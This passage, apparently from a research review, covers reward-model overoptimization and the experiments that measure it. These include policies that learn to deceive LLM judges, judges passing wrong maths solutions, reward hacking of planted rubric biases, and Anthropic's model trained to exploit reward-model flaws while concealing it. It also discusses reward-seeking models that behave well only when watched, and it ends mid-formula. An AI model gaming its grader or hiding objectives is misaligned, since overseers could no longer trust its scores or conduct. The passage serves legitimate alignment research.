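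Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) because human labels were too expensive. Estimating how often people prefer one policy's answers to another's takes many labels, especially when the differences are small, and fitting a curve requires many such estimates. The gold model is generally much larger than the proxies. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), this difference in size imitates the real situation, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

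One of the main problems of real RLHF is that people sometimes choose an answer that only looks good. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. A simulation can't reproduce that kind of error, because the gold model's labels are right by definition. Gold and proxy models are also similar networks and may share blind spots. If a policy exploits a shared blind spot, both scores go up and the simulation records a success.

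### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues reused the InstructGPT set-up. InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters, served as the gold model and labelled 100,000 pairs, a tenth of them held out for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, was optimized through best-of-n sampling or through PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. Two formulas fitted the resulting true reward well:

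$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in true reward over the starting policy $\pi_0$, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and on the optimization method. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward climbs at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the benefit wears off. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

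The KL divergence of best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With illustrative coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-n formula gives the following gains.

| Responses drawn (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

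For best-of-n, the peak lies at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, here 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, and its height is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$, here 1. For reinforcement learning, the peak lies at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and its height is $\beta d$. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is a gain of 1.48 at $d \approx 7.4$, or a KL divergence of about 55. This difference is consistent with the experiments, where reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both while improving the policy and while damaging it. A KL limit that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

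The single peak is what the theorem on bounded true rewards leads one to expect, and the decline is gentler than in the example of the made-up sources. Gao and colleagues also worked out what kind of error could cause it. Suppose the score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected true reward of a response with score $c$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true reward}\mid \text{score}=c] = c\cdot\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2},$$

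where $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance of the true reward and $\sigma^2$ that of the noise. If the two are equal, half of any gain in score is real. Noise of this kind makes the score too optimistic but never makes the true reward fall. The measured curves do fall, so the proxies must also have had other errors. Gao and colleagues mainly blame responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

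### Larger reward models and more data

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. In the best-of-n formula, halving $\beta$ at the same $\alpha$ doubles the height of the peak and moves it to four times the KL divergence. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to random guessing. Using four times as many comparisons clearly improved the true reward, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to it.

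The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early, in that it didn't raise the true reward available at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, but it fits the theoretical finding that the penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works.

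The same pattern appears in DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO-type training, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well as the formula.

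Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the question with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They first proved a limit for a simplified model with normally distributed true rewards:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma_r\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

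Here $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm of the amount of data, moving the policy further can't raise the limit. In the experiments, the peak true reward followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels were free of noise. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fit almost as well. Under either fit, the peak reward grows slowly with more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, for example, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The experiments used best-of-n and reweighted sampled responses, so they don't show whether the law holds when a policy is trained.

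### Accuracy and the outcome of training

Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same error on held-out pairs would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and training data. They found weak evidence for this. If it were true, a developer could judge how well a reward model would withstand optimization almost entirely from its benchmark score.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the idea using accuracy as the metric. They assembled 112,400 preference pairs from public datasets and trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They optimized the policy, also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with either best-of-1,280 sampling or PPO without a KL penalty.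 The test pairs and the 2,733 optimization prompts came from RewardBench.

Their outcome measure is the share of the achievable gain that the policy obtains:

$$\frac{J^*(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J^*(\pi_0)}{J^*(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J^*(\pi_0)}$$

The same procedure produces both policies, using the proxy reward model for $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$ and the gold model, which gives the true reward, for $\pi_{\text{gold}}$. If the true reward starts at 1.0 and reaches 3.0 with the gold model but 2.2 with the proxy, the proxy achieves 60% of the gold model's gain.

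More accurate proxies tended to produce better policies. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and outcome, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relation weak, which somewhat understates a correlation of 0.75. But proxies of similar accuracy could lead to quite different outcomes, and the most accurate proxy often did not produce the best policy. To measure this, they averaged one divided by the rank of the policy that the most accurate proxy produced. The score would be 1 if that policy always ranked first and 0.5 if it always ranked second. It was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, while a random choice among nine proxies would average 0.31.

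This finding qualifies the theorem of Razin and colleagues, which shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy less effectively than a very inaccurate one. Such pairs exist, but when reward models are trained in the ordinary way and differ only in label noise, the more accurate ones usually train better policies.

Label noise is only one source of error, and it may lower accuracy only slightly. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), swapping 10% of the labels in a public preference dataset lowered a reward model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Wen and colleagues also made one group of reward models that differed in size, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and another that differed in the amount of training data. Accuracy predicted the best-of-n outcome much less well in the second group, possibly because those models were so similar in accuracy.

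They then asked how much overoptimization a given accuracy should imply. If the only error is independent, normally distributed noise, an accuracy of $A$ means that a share $\sin^2(\pi(A-\tfrac12))$ of the gain in score is real (here $\pi$ is the number, not the policy). At 75% accuracy the share is 50%, and at 90% it is about 90%. Several measured results were far from this curve. The true reward hardly fell during optimization with one gold model, but with another it fell for nearly every proxy, even where accuracy was similar. Independent noise can't produce such declines, so those proxies presumably had a more harmful kind of error that accuracy didn't detect.

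### Which test items predict better

Testing reward models on responses from the policy they will train did not consistently improve the correlation. With test responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself, the correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n. However, these responses came from the policy before training, so the test still contained little of what a heavily optimized policy would write.

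The quality of the responses mattered more than their source. The most predictive pairs for best-of-n compared a middling response with a poor one, while those for PPO compared one of the best responses with a middling one. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to PPO's stronger optimization, which pushes the policy into the range where only the ranking of very good responses still matters. Benchmarks made of good answers and obvious failures would miss errors in that range.

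The correlations also depended on the prompts. Under best-of-n, accuracy on code was the best predictor of the outcome on code (0.72), and accuracy on mathematics was the best predictor of the outcome on mathematics (0.61). Under PPO, the correlation for mathematics was only 0.15. The correlation between accuracy on the safety pairs and the outcome on safety prompts fell less, from 0.69 under best-of-n to 0.53 under PPO, although the outcome here is only another reward model's score for the responses. Rewording the test prompts left the best-of-n correlations mostly intact but steadily weakened those for PPO.

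Ranking five responses per prompt instead of two improved prediction slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. With a fixed labelling budget, the advantage soon shrank for best-of-n and was not significant for PPO.

All these figures are less precise than they look. In a separate set of PPO runs with different KL penalties, the correlation rose from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.67 with a moderate one. The main experiment used the same reward models, also without a penalty, and gave 0.61. Since the two results without a penalty differ by 0.13, a difference of 0.03 between two test sets means little.

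### The accuracy paradox and overoptimization as a yardstick

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) claims that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than the most accurate ones. The team trained T5 models, a small and older family of language models, to write long answers to factual questions. The reward models scored relevance, factuality or completeness, and the team saved versions of them at many stages of training, with accuracies from 44% to 77%. PPO stopped when the policy moved too far from its starting point. On all three qualities, the best policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy.

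The weak point is the ground truth, which consisted of three further reward models with accuracies of 70% for relevance, 78% for factuality and 71% for completeness. These are about the same as the best accuracies among the reward models under test, so the ground truth could not establish that a policy trained on the most accurate ones was worse. The best of many noisy results could also have fallen in the middle of the accuracy range by chance. Chen and colleagues suspect overfitting. Reward variance is another possible explanation, since the most successful reward models gave more varied scores than the most accurate ones for relevance and completeness, but less varied scores for factuality. Chen and colleagues call for tests with other data and larger models.

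If accuracy is an imperfect guide, a benchmark could instead aim to predict overoptimization. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* introduced RewardMATH, which compares one correct solution with many wrong ones. Its scores correlated strongly with the results of optimized policies, while RewardBench's correlated weakly. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) judged benchmark designs by their relation to the degree of overoptimization, but they recommend using that degree as a tool and not as the end goal. This caution is sensible because a reward model that gave random scores would be useless, yet it would never make the true reward fall under best-of-n, since it would return an average response every time.

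### LLM judges as the reward

Newer simulations replace scalar reward models with LLM judges, and in these the standard used as the true reward starts to become unreliable itself. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to imitate its scores, some scoring directly and others reasoning first, and then served as the reward for GRPO. After training, both kinds agreed with the gold judge to a fairly similar degree on a fixed test set.

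With the judges that scored directly, the judge's score kept rising while the gold score fell, as Gao and colleagues had found. With the reasoning judges, the gold score rose to very high levels, which would have counted as a success in any earlier simulation. But when Liu and colleagues read the responses, they found that the policy had learned a systematic way to deceive the gold judge, even though the judge's instructions included safeguards against such tricks. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the usual judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, where a policy with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

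Gao and colleagues had already warned that their curves might no longer hold once policies could manipulate a reward model. They thought their own models were too weak to do so.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about reasoning. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on votes on stories posted to Reddit. Smaller judges then supplied fresh preference pairs for DPO throughout training. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the judges that answered directly produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, five of them by a clear margin. One version of a reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy.

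The two studies differ in task, training method and gold judge. Liu and colleagues' gold judge reasons before scoring, and their reasoning judges learned from its reasoning, while Raychev and colleagues' gold judge answers directly. In both studies, the kind of judge that resembled the gold judge did better. Raychev and colleagues raise the possibility that this resemblance explains their results. A check with a different judge did little to rule this out, since policies trained by the direct judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons. Even so, judges of similar accuracy can train very different policies, which *R-Align* (2026) also found for two generative reward models.

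### Simulations with checkable answers

Maths problems have known correct answers, so a policy's solutions can be checked even when they fool the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 policies with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A judge read each solution without seeing the correct answer, and the reward was its confidence that the solution was right. The table shows results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, which solved 33% of held-out problems before training. Pairwise accuracy, also measured before training, is the chance that the judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one.

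| Judge | Pairwise accuracy | Solutions accepted, start → step 150 | Problems solved at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74% | 68% → 100% | 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 76% | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76% | 60% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 83% | 59% → 94% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 60% → 88% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84% | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 47% → 58% | 33% |

Every judge accepted more solutions as training went on, but none of the policies became detectably better at maths. Training with the weaker judges nearly destroyed the policy's ability. Even the strongest judge could miss simple errors, and at one point it accepted a larger policy's fluent solution in which 5 + 8 + 28 came to 31. Training the small policy on the correct answers didn't detectably improve it either, so the judges don't fully explain the lack of progress. For a policy with 1.5 billion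 parameters, training on correct answers raised the share of problems solved by about 5 percentage points, and no judge produced a comparable average gain.

Low pairwise accuracy was a useful warning of deception here. Across twelve combinations of judge and policy, higher accuracy went with less deception late in training (correlation −0.69, uncertainty range −0.94 to −0.14). The accuracy test used the starting policy's own solutions to the kind of problem it would train on, which is about as close as a test can get to the training run.

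*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in automatic grading, cites work that found a similar trend. Judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than it started, while judges at 92% or more improved it. The survey adds that errors do much less damage when the policy can't exploit them. Faulty tests for one set of programming tasks inflated the reward but didn't change the policy's real performance, much as the theory predicts for mistakes on responses that the policy rarely writes. These thresholds don't transfer to ordinary preference data, where disagreement among raters already limits accuracy.

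## Training experiments that measure safety

Most of the simulations scored the policy with a second reward model, which shows little about whether the policy would help with a crime or break a promise. A smaller group of experiments trains a policy on a modified reward and then tests its conduct directly, for example by counting how often it complies with harmful requests.

Some of these experiments grade outputs with a reward model trained on safety labels, while others use a ready-made safety classifier or an LLM judge. Much of the evidence on wider effects comes from experiments graded by automatic code tests, which reward-model benchmarks would not cover.

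### Noisy and corrected safety labels

In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether better safety labels lead to a safer policy. They took PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of conversations rated for the severity of any harm, and reduced each rating to one of two labels. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the others at random. The chance of a flip varied by response, because real annotators disagree more about some responses than others.

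The team trained one reward model on the uncorrected noisy labels. Four others used earlier methods for handling label errors (NDX, SelectiveRM, FasTEN and TrainRef). The sixth used the team's own method, CleanRM, which compares the noisy labels with the clean 5% to estimate how likely each response is to be mislabeled.

CleanRM then corrects the training loss. Let $\mu$ be the chance that a good response carries the label "bad", and $\nu$ the chance that a bad response carries the label "good". For a response labelled "good", the corrected loss is

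$$\tilde{\ell}_1 = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1 - \mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu},$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ are the ordinary losses for the labels "good" and "bad". The formula for a response labelled "bad" swaps $\ell_1$ with $\ell_0$ and $\mu$ with $\nu$. Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true label. For example, a reward model that gives a good response a 90% chance of being good has a true loss of 0.11. With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\nu = 0.1$, the corrected loss is −0.52 if the label is right and 2.62 if it is wrong, and 0.8 × (−0.52) + 0.2 × 2.62 is again 0.11. The method therefore works only as well as its estimates of $\mu$ and $\nu$.

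Each of the six reward models was used to train two policies, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, for 20 GRPO updates. The trained policies then responded to three sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training. The sets were 2,000 prompts from HarmBench, prompts from FFT designed to elicit toxic text, and prompts from DAN that users had shared on Reddit and Discord. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, labelled each response safe or unsafe. The table shows the share of safe responses and each reward model's fit to clean test labels (R², where 1 is a perfect fit).

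| Reward model | Fit to clean labels | Qwen: HarmBench | Qwen: FFT | Qwen: DAN | Llama: HarmBench | Llama: FFT | Llama: DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.652 | 0.665 | 0.287 | 0.595 | 0.522 | 0.399 | 0.463 |
| FasTEN | 0.733 | 0.689 | 0.354 | 0.623 | 0.611 | 0.432 | 0.500 |
| NDX | 0.757 | 0.705 | 0.401 | 0.647 | 0.635 | 0.509 | 0.517 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.769 | 0.727 | 0.432 | 0.661 | 0.648 | 0.544 | 0.531 |
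| TrainRef | 0.771 | 0.749 | 0.443 | 0.678 | 0.667 | 0.559 | 0.540 |
| CleanRM | 0.803 | 0.794 | 0.515 | 0.750 | 0.696 | 0.582 | 0.575 |

The six rank in the same order in every column. Pan and colleagues give one score per combination and don't show how much it would vary between training runs, but the pattern is unlikely to be luck. Six policies in random order would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching the order of the reward models, and the policies matched it for both Qwen and Llama. Since the six reward models differed only in how they handled the same faulty labels, the experiment is good evidence that errors in safety labels pass through the reward model and make the policy less safe. The result also agrees with the label-noise simulations by Wen and colleagues.

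The size of the effect in practice is harder to judge. Random flips are a milder error than a mistake that most annotators share, such as a preference for confident answers. No policy learned from fully clean labels, so the scores don't show how much of the damage CleanRM repaired. The judge counted every refusal as safe, so a policy that refused all requests would have scored 1.0, and the team did not report how the policies handled harmless requests. Pan and colleagues stopped training after 20 updates to avoid overoptimization, so the results don't cover reward-model flaws that longer training might exploit.

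### A commercial safety judge as the reward

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, trained for longer, also tested harmless requests, and used a grader whose flaws had not been introduced on purpose. The grader, Jev, is a commercial model that answers a fixed yes-or-no question with a probability. Lee and colleagues calculated rewards from these probabilities instead of training a reward model. For harmful prompts, the reward was one minus the probability that the response was harmful. For all other prompts, it was one minus the probability that the response was a refusal, so a policy could not succeed by refusing everything.

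Before training, Lee and colleagues checked the judge, Jev, against human labels. Developers often accept such a judge's confident verdicts and send only the uncertain ones to a stronger, more expensive judge. They set the cutoff for Jev at 93% confidence. At that cutoff, Jev passed 30 of 267 harmful test responses (11.2%) as safe, so a stronger judge would never see them. It never flagged a harmless response. A newer version of Jev passed 29 harmful responses as safe.

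Other safety classifiers offered little independent protection. Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 of the 30 responses that Jev missed with high confidence, and WildGuard missed 16. If the errors of Jev and Llama Guard 3 had been unrelated, the two would have shared only about three of those 30 misses.

A fixed test therefore found a weakness in the grader before any training. To see whether a policy would exploit it, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO for 300 steps, twice for each form of the reward. One variant added a helpfulness score on the harmless prompts. Another replaced Jev's probability with a reward of 1 if the chance of harm was below 50% and 0 otherwise.

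| Reward | HarmBench attacks that succeed | Refusals of borderline harmless prompts | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Probability plus helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Yes/no | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |

Each cell gives the results of the two training runs. HarmBench here means 300 harmful requests without the jailbreaks that Pan and colleagues added, and a lower score is safer. The win rate comes from an LLM judge's comparisons on everyday instructions.

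With the helpfulness score, successful attacks fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3%, and the model also became more useful. Plain probability made it safer but less useful. The side effects were worse for the other policy, Qwen2.5-7B. Plain probability cut successful attacks on it from 24.0% to about 5%, but its refusals of borderline harmless prompts rose from 17.9% to 47.8% in one run and 76.9% in the other. Part of its apparent safety may therefore be a general tendency to refuse.

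A single test at the end of training can also mislead. In one run that used GPT-4o mini's yes/no verdicts as the reward for harmful prompts, 73% of HarmBench attacks succeeded at step 100, 1.7% at step 200 and 7.7% at step 300.

### The share and the amount of missed harm

A policy can become safer overall while more of its remaining harmful responses fall where the judge is blind. Lee and colleagues separated these effects with two measures. The share of missed harm is the proportion of harmful responses that the judge confidently passes. The amount is the number of such responses divided by all responses to harmful prompts:

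$$\text{amount} = \frac{\text{harmful responses}}{\text{all responses}} \times \frac{\text{missed harmful responses}}{\text{harmful responses}}$$

A different classifier, Qwen3Guard, labeled responses as harmful or not and was not used in the reward. The table compares Llama's first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299.

| Reward | Harmful responses | Share missed | Amount missed |
|---|---|---|---|
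| Probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| Yes/no, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Yes/no, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

With the probability reward, the share of harm that Jev missed rose because training removed the harm it could detect faster than the harm it couldn't. The rising share alone would have looked like reward hacking, but the amount of missed harm fell in all 11 runs with a probability reward from Jev, including those with the helpfulness score. In seven of those runs, it fell by more than chance would explain.

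The yes/no reward led to a worse result. In the second run, harmful responses fell by about a third, but those that Jev confidently passed nearly doubled. HarmBench attacks also succeeded less often than before training, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have seen an improvement. The probability runs used the same judge, so the form of the reward probably caused the difference, although the team tested the yes/no reward only on Llama and in only two runs.

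The yes/no reward gave the policy fewer harmful prompts to learn from than the probability reward did. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if all eight sampled responses earn the same reward, which happened for 92% of the harmful prompts with the yes/no reward and 70 to 75% with the probability reward. A yes/no reward also treats a response with a 40% chance of being harmful the same as one with a 1% chance. These differences don't fully explain why the missed harm grew. Most of the statistically significant growth was on medical and mental-health prompts, but a second classifier, gpt-oss-120b, did not confirm the rise on those prompts.

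The results also depended on which model judged the responses. When WildGuard replaced Jev as the source of the probability reward, the amount of missed harm showed no clear change under Qwen3Guard's labels. Under gpt-oss-120b's labels, it rose in both runs, in one of them from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the responses behind that rise began like refusals but then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so a team relying on it alone would have missed the problem.

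Because these measurements all depend on classifiers, two people labelled 200 responses from the end of two of the Llama runs that used the probability reward. Of 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had marked as unsafe or controversial, only 13.3% were harmful according to the final human label (uncertainty range 5.0 to 23.3%). Lee and colleagues conclude that the classifiers overstated the level of missed harm seven- to ninefold.

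The annotators also had trouble with these cases. Their overall agreement was 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they never both called a confidently passed response harmful. Ten of the responses that Jev confidently passed were harmful by the final label. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one. Some of Jev's misses may therefore be cases where people can't agree on what counts as harm. The audit included no yes/no or WildGuard runs, so it doesn't show whether human annotators would confirm the increases in those runs.

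### Flaws planted on purpose

Jev's errors came with the product, and Lee and colleagues had to estimate them with other imperfect judges. Researchers who plant a flaw themselves know exactly which responses earn an undeserved reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws in an LLM judge that scored responses against rubrics. The reward was

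$$r_{\text{biased}} = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is the judge's ordinary score and $b$ is 1 if the response has a feature the researchers have chosen to reward, and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the response itself. The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two kinds of task, following detailed instructions and answering health questions, and planted one feature at a time. This gave eight settings. For comparison, they also trained the model on each kind of task with the clean score alone.

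Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight. Wang and colleagues defined its start as the step when the biased reward had diverged from the clean one and the planted feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Early link with success | Hacking starts at step | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
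| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Blessing | – | Never | – |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| Health | Words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Format | – | Never | – |

Instruction following was tested on IFBench and health on HealthBench. Training on the clean score from an unbiased judge gave 33.3 on IFBench and 47.4 on HealthBench, and every policy that hacked its reward did worse. Self-praise was the most damaging, leaving the policy below the 31.7 and 42.8 that the model scored before training.

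The early link with success is an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. It divides the odds that a successful response has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one has it, so 1 means no link. Features with a ratio near 1 or above usually took over sooner, while self-praise, which was less common in successful responses, took more than 450 steps to do so. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with good work if the two often occur together. There were only six runs, but the ordering held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus in a selection of runs.

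The policy did not hack the reward for phrases of blessing in instruction tasks or for the chosen format in health answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features appeared too rarely in the policy's responses for training to reinforce them, and that a longer run might have done so. A short training run without signs of hacking is weak evidence that a judge is safe to use, as Shang and colleagues' theoretical result on rare errors would suggest.

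Other tests did not always show the damage. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares responses to general requests, the policy that learned self-praise on instruction tasks scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained on the clean score. Wang and colleagues suspect the benchmark's judge has similar preferences.

This is one of the clearest designs available for showing cause, because the clean and biased runs use the same policy, tasks and judge and differ only in the bonus. The experiment measures the quality of instruction following and health answers, not harmful compliance, although bad health advice is also a safety problem.

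The planted flaws are similar in kind to natural ones. Wang and colleagues cite reports of self-praise and flattering tone from ordinary rubric-based training, and audits of finished reward models have found comparable preferences. But a planted flaw is much simpler. Its bonus depends on a single feature, is always the same size, and is large relative to the clean score of 0.5 above which the team counted a response as successful. A real reward model has many weaker preferences that overlap with one another and with quality. Weaker preferences should be slower to exploit, but the link with early success suggests that a preference for something good answers often have, such as length or a confident tone, could be exploited early. The experiment shows that a bias of this kind can take over training, but it can't be used to estimate the rate at which real biases do so.

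Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that looks for hacking in training logs without seeing the clean score. It found all six cases, and its estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. Developers may therefore be able to catch some flaws during training that no earlier test of the judge revealed.

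### Teaching a model about its grader

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about flaws in reward models and trained it to exploit them. They taught it through synthetic document finetuning, which continues a model's training on invented articles, memos and papers written as though some claim were true. These documents described what reward models prefer. According to Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the model then generalized from these beliefs and behaved accordingly.

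This matters for reward-model benchmarks because it suggests a second way for a flaw to cause bad behaviour. A language model that has learned which flaws exist could aim for them without first finding each one by chance, and the rarity of the flawed response would then protect less than the theory suggests.

Anthropic built a model to test auditing methods, and four teams of people investigated it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a replication for other researchers to study in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, where they describe the original as trained to exploit systematic biases in RLHF reward models while concealing that it did so. Anthropic deliberately trained both behaviors, so the model shows that a policy can have such an objective, but not that ordinary RLHF would produce one.

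### Misbehaviour beyond the graded task

In the experiments described so far, flawed rewards mostly damaged the kind of behaviour they scored. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic examined a wider effect in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). Their flawed graders were automatic checks on coding tasks, not learned reward models. Højmark and colleagues summarize the work as showing that rewarding a model for unintended hacks made it more likely to misbehave on prompts unlike those in training. They attribute this to the model treating the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

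One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers state in the training prompt that the shortcut is allowed, so taking it no longer conflicts with the model's instructions. Højmark and colleagues report that this partly prevents the spread, but they cite later work in which inoculated models still generalized in undesirable ways. If permission alone reduces the spread, then at least some of the harm must come from the conflict between what developers ask for and what they reward.

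The result applies to learned reward models only by analogy. A reward model that favours flattery also rewards something its developers did not intend, but flattery may look less like cheating to the language model than passing a test without doing the work. The evidence does not show whether a reward model's subtler errors would lead to the same spread. The failures that OpenAI reported for GPT-4o and Google reported for Gemini are closer to that case, but neither was a controlled experiment.

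### Reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied what kind of model this training might produce. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards. Meinke (2026), who supervised the study, distinguishes this from reward hacking with examples in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A well-known AI that learned to spin a boat in a game for a high score hacked its reward without any concept of a reward. Another model might consider cheating on a coding task, decide that a grader would notice, and solve the task properly. That model is reward-seeking but does no hacking, and it behaves well only as long as it expects someone to check.

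The difficulty is that an honest model and a reward-seeking one act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Telling a model in the prompt that the grader wants something else is unreliable, because the model may not believe it or may recognize a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore used synthetic documents, as Marks and colleagues had done. They made two copies of a model. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain style of code and that another party, such as OpenAI's leadership or the users, prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use the style:

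$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

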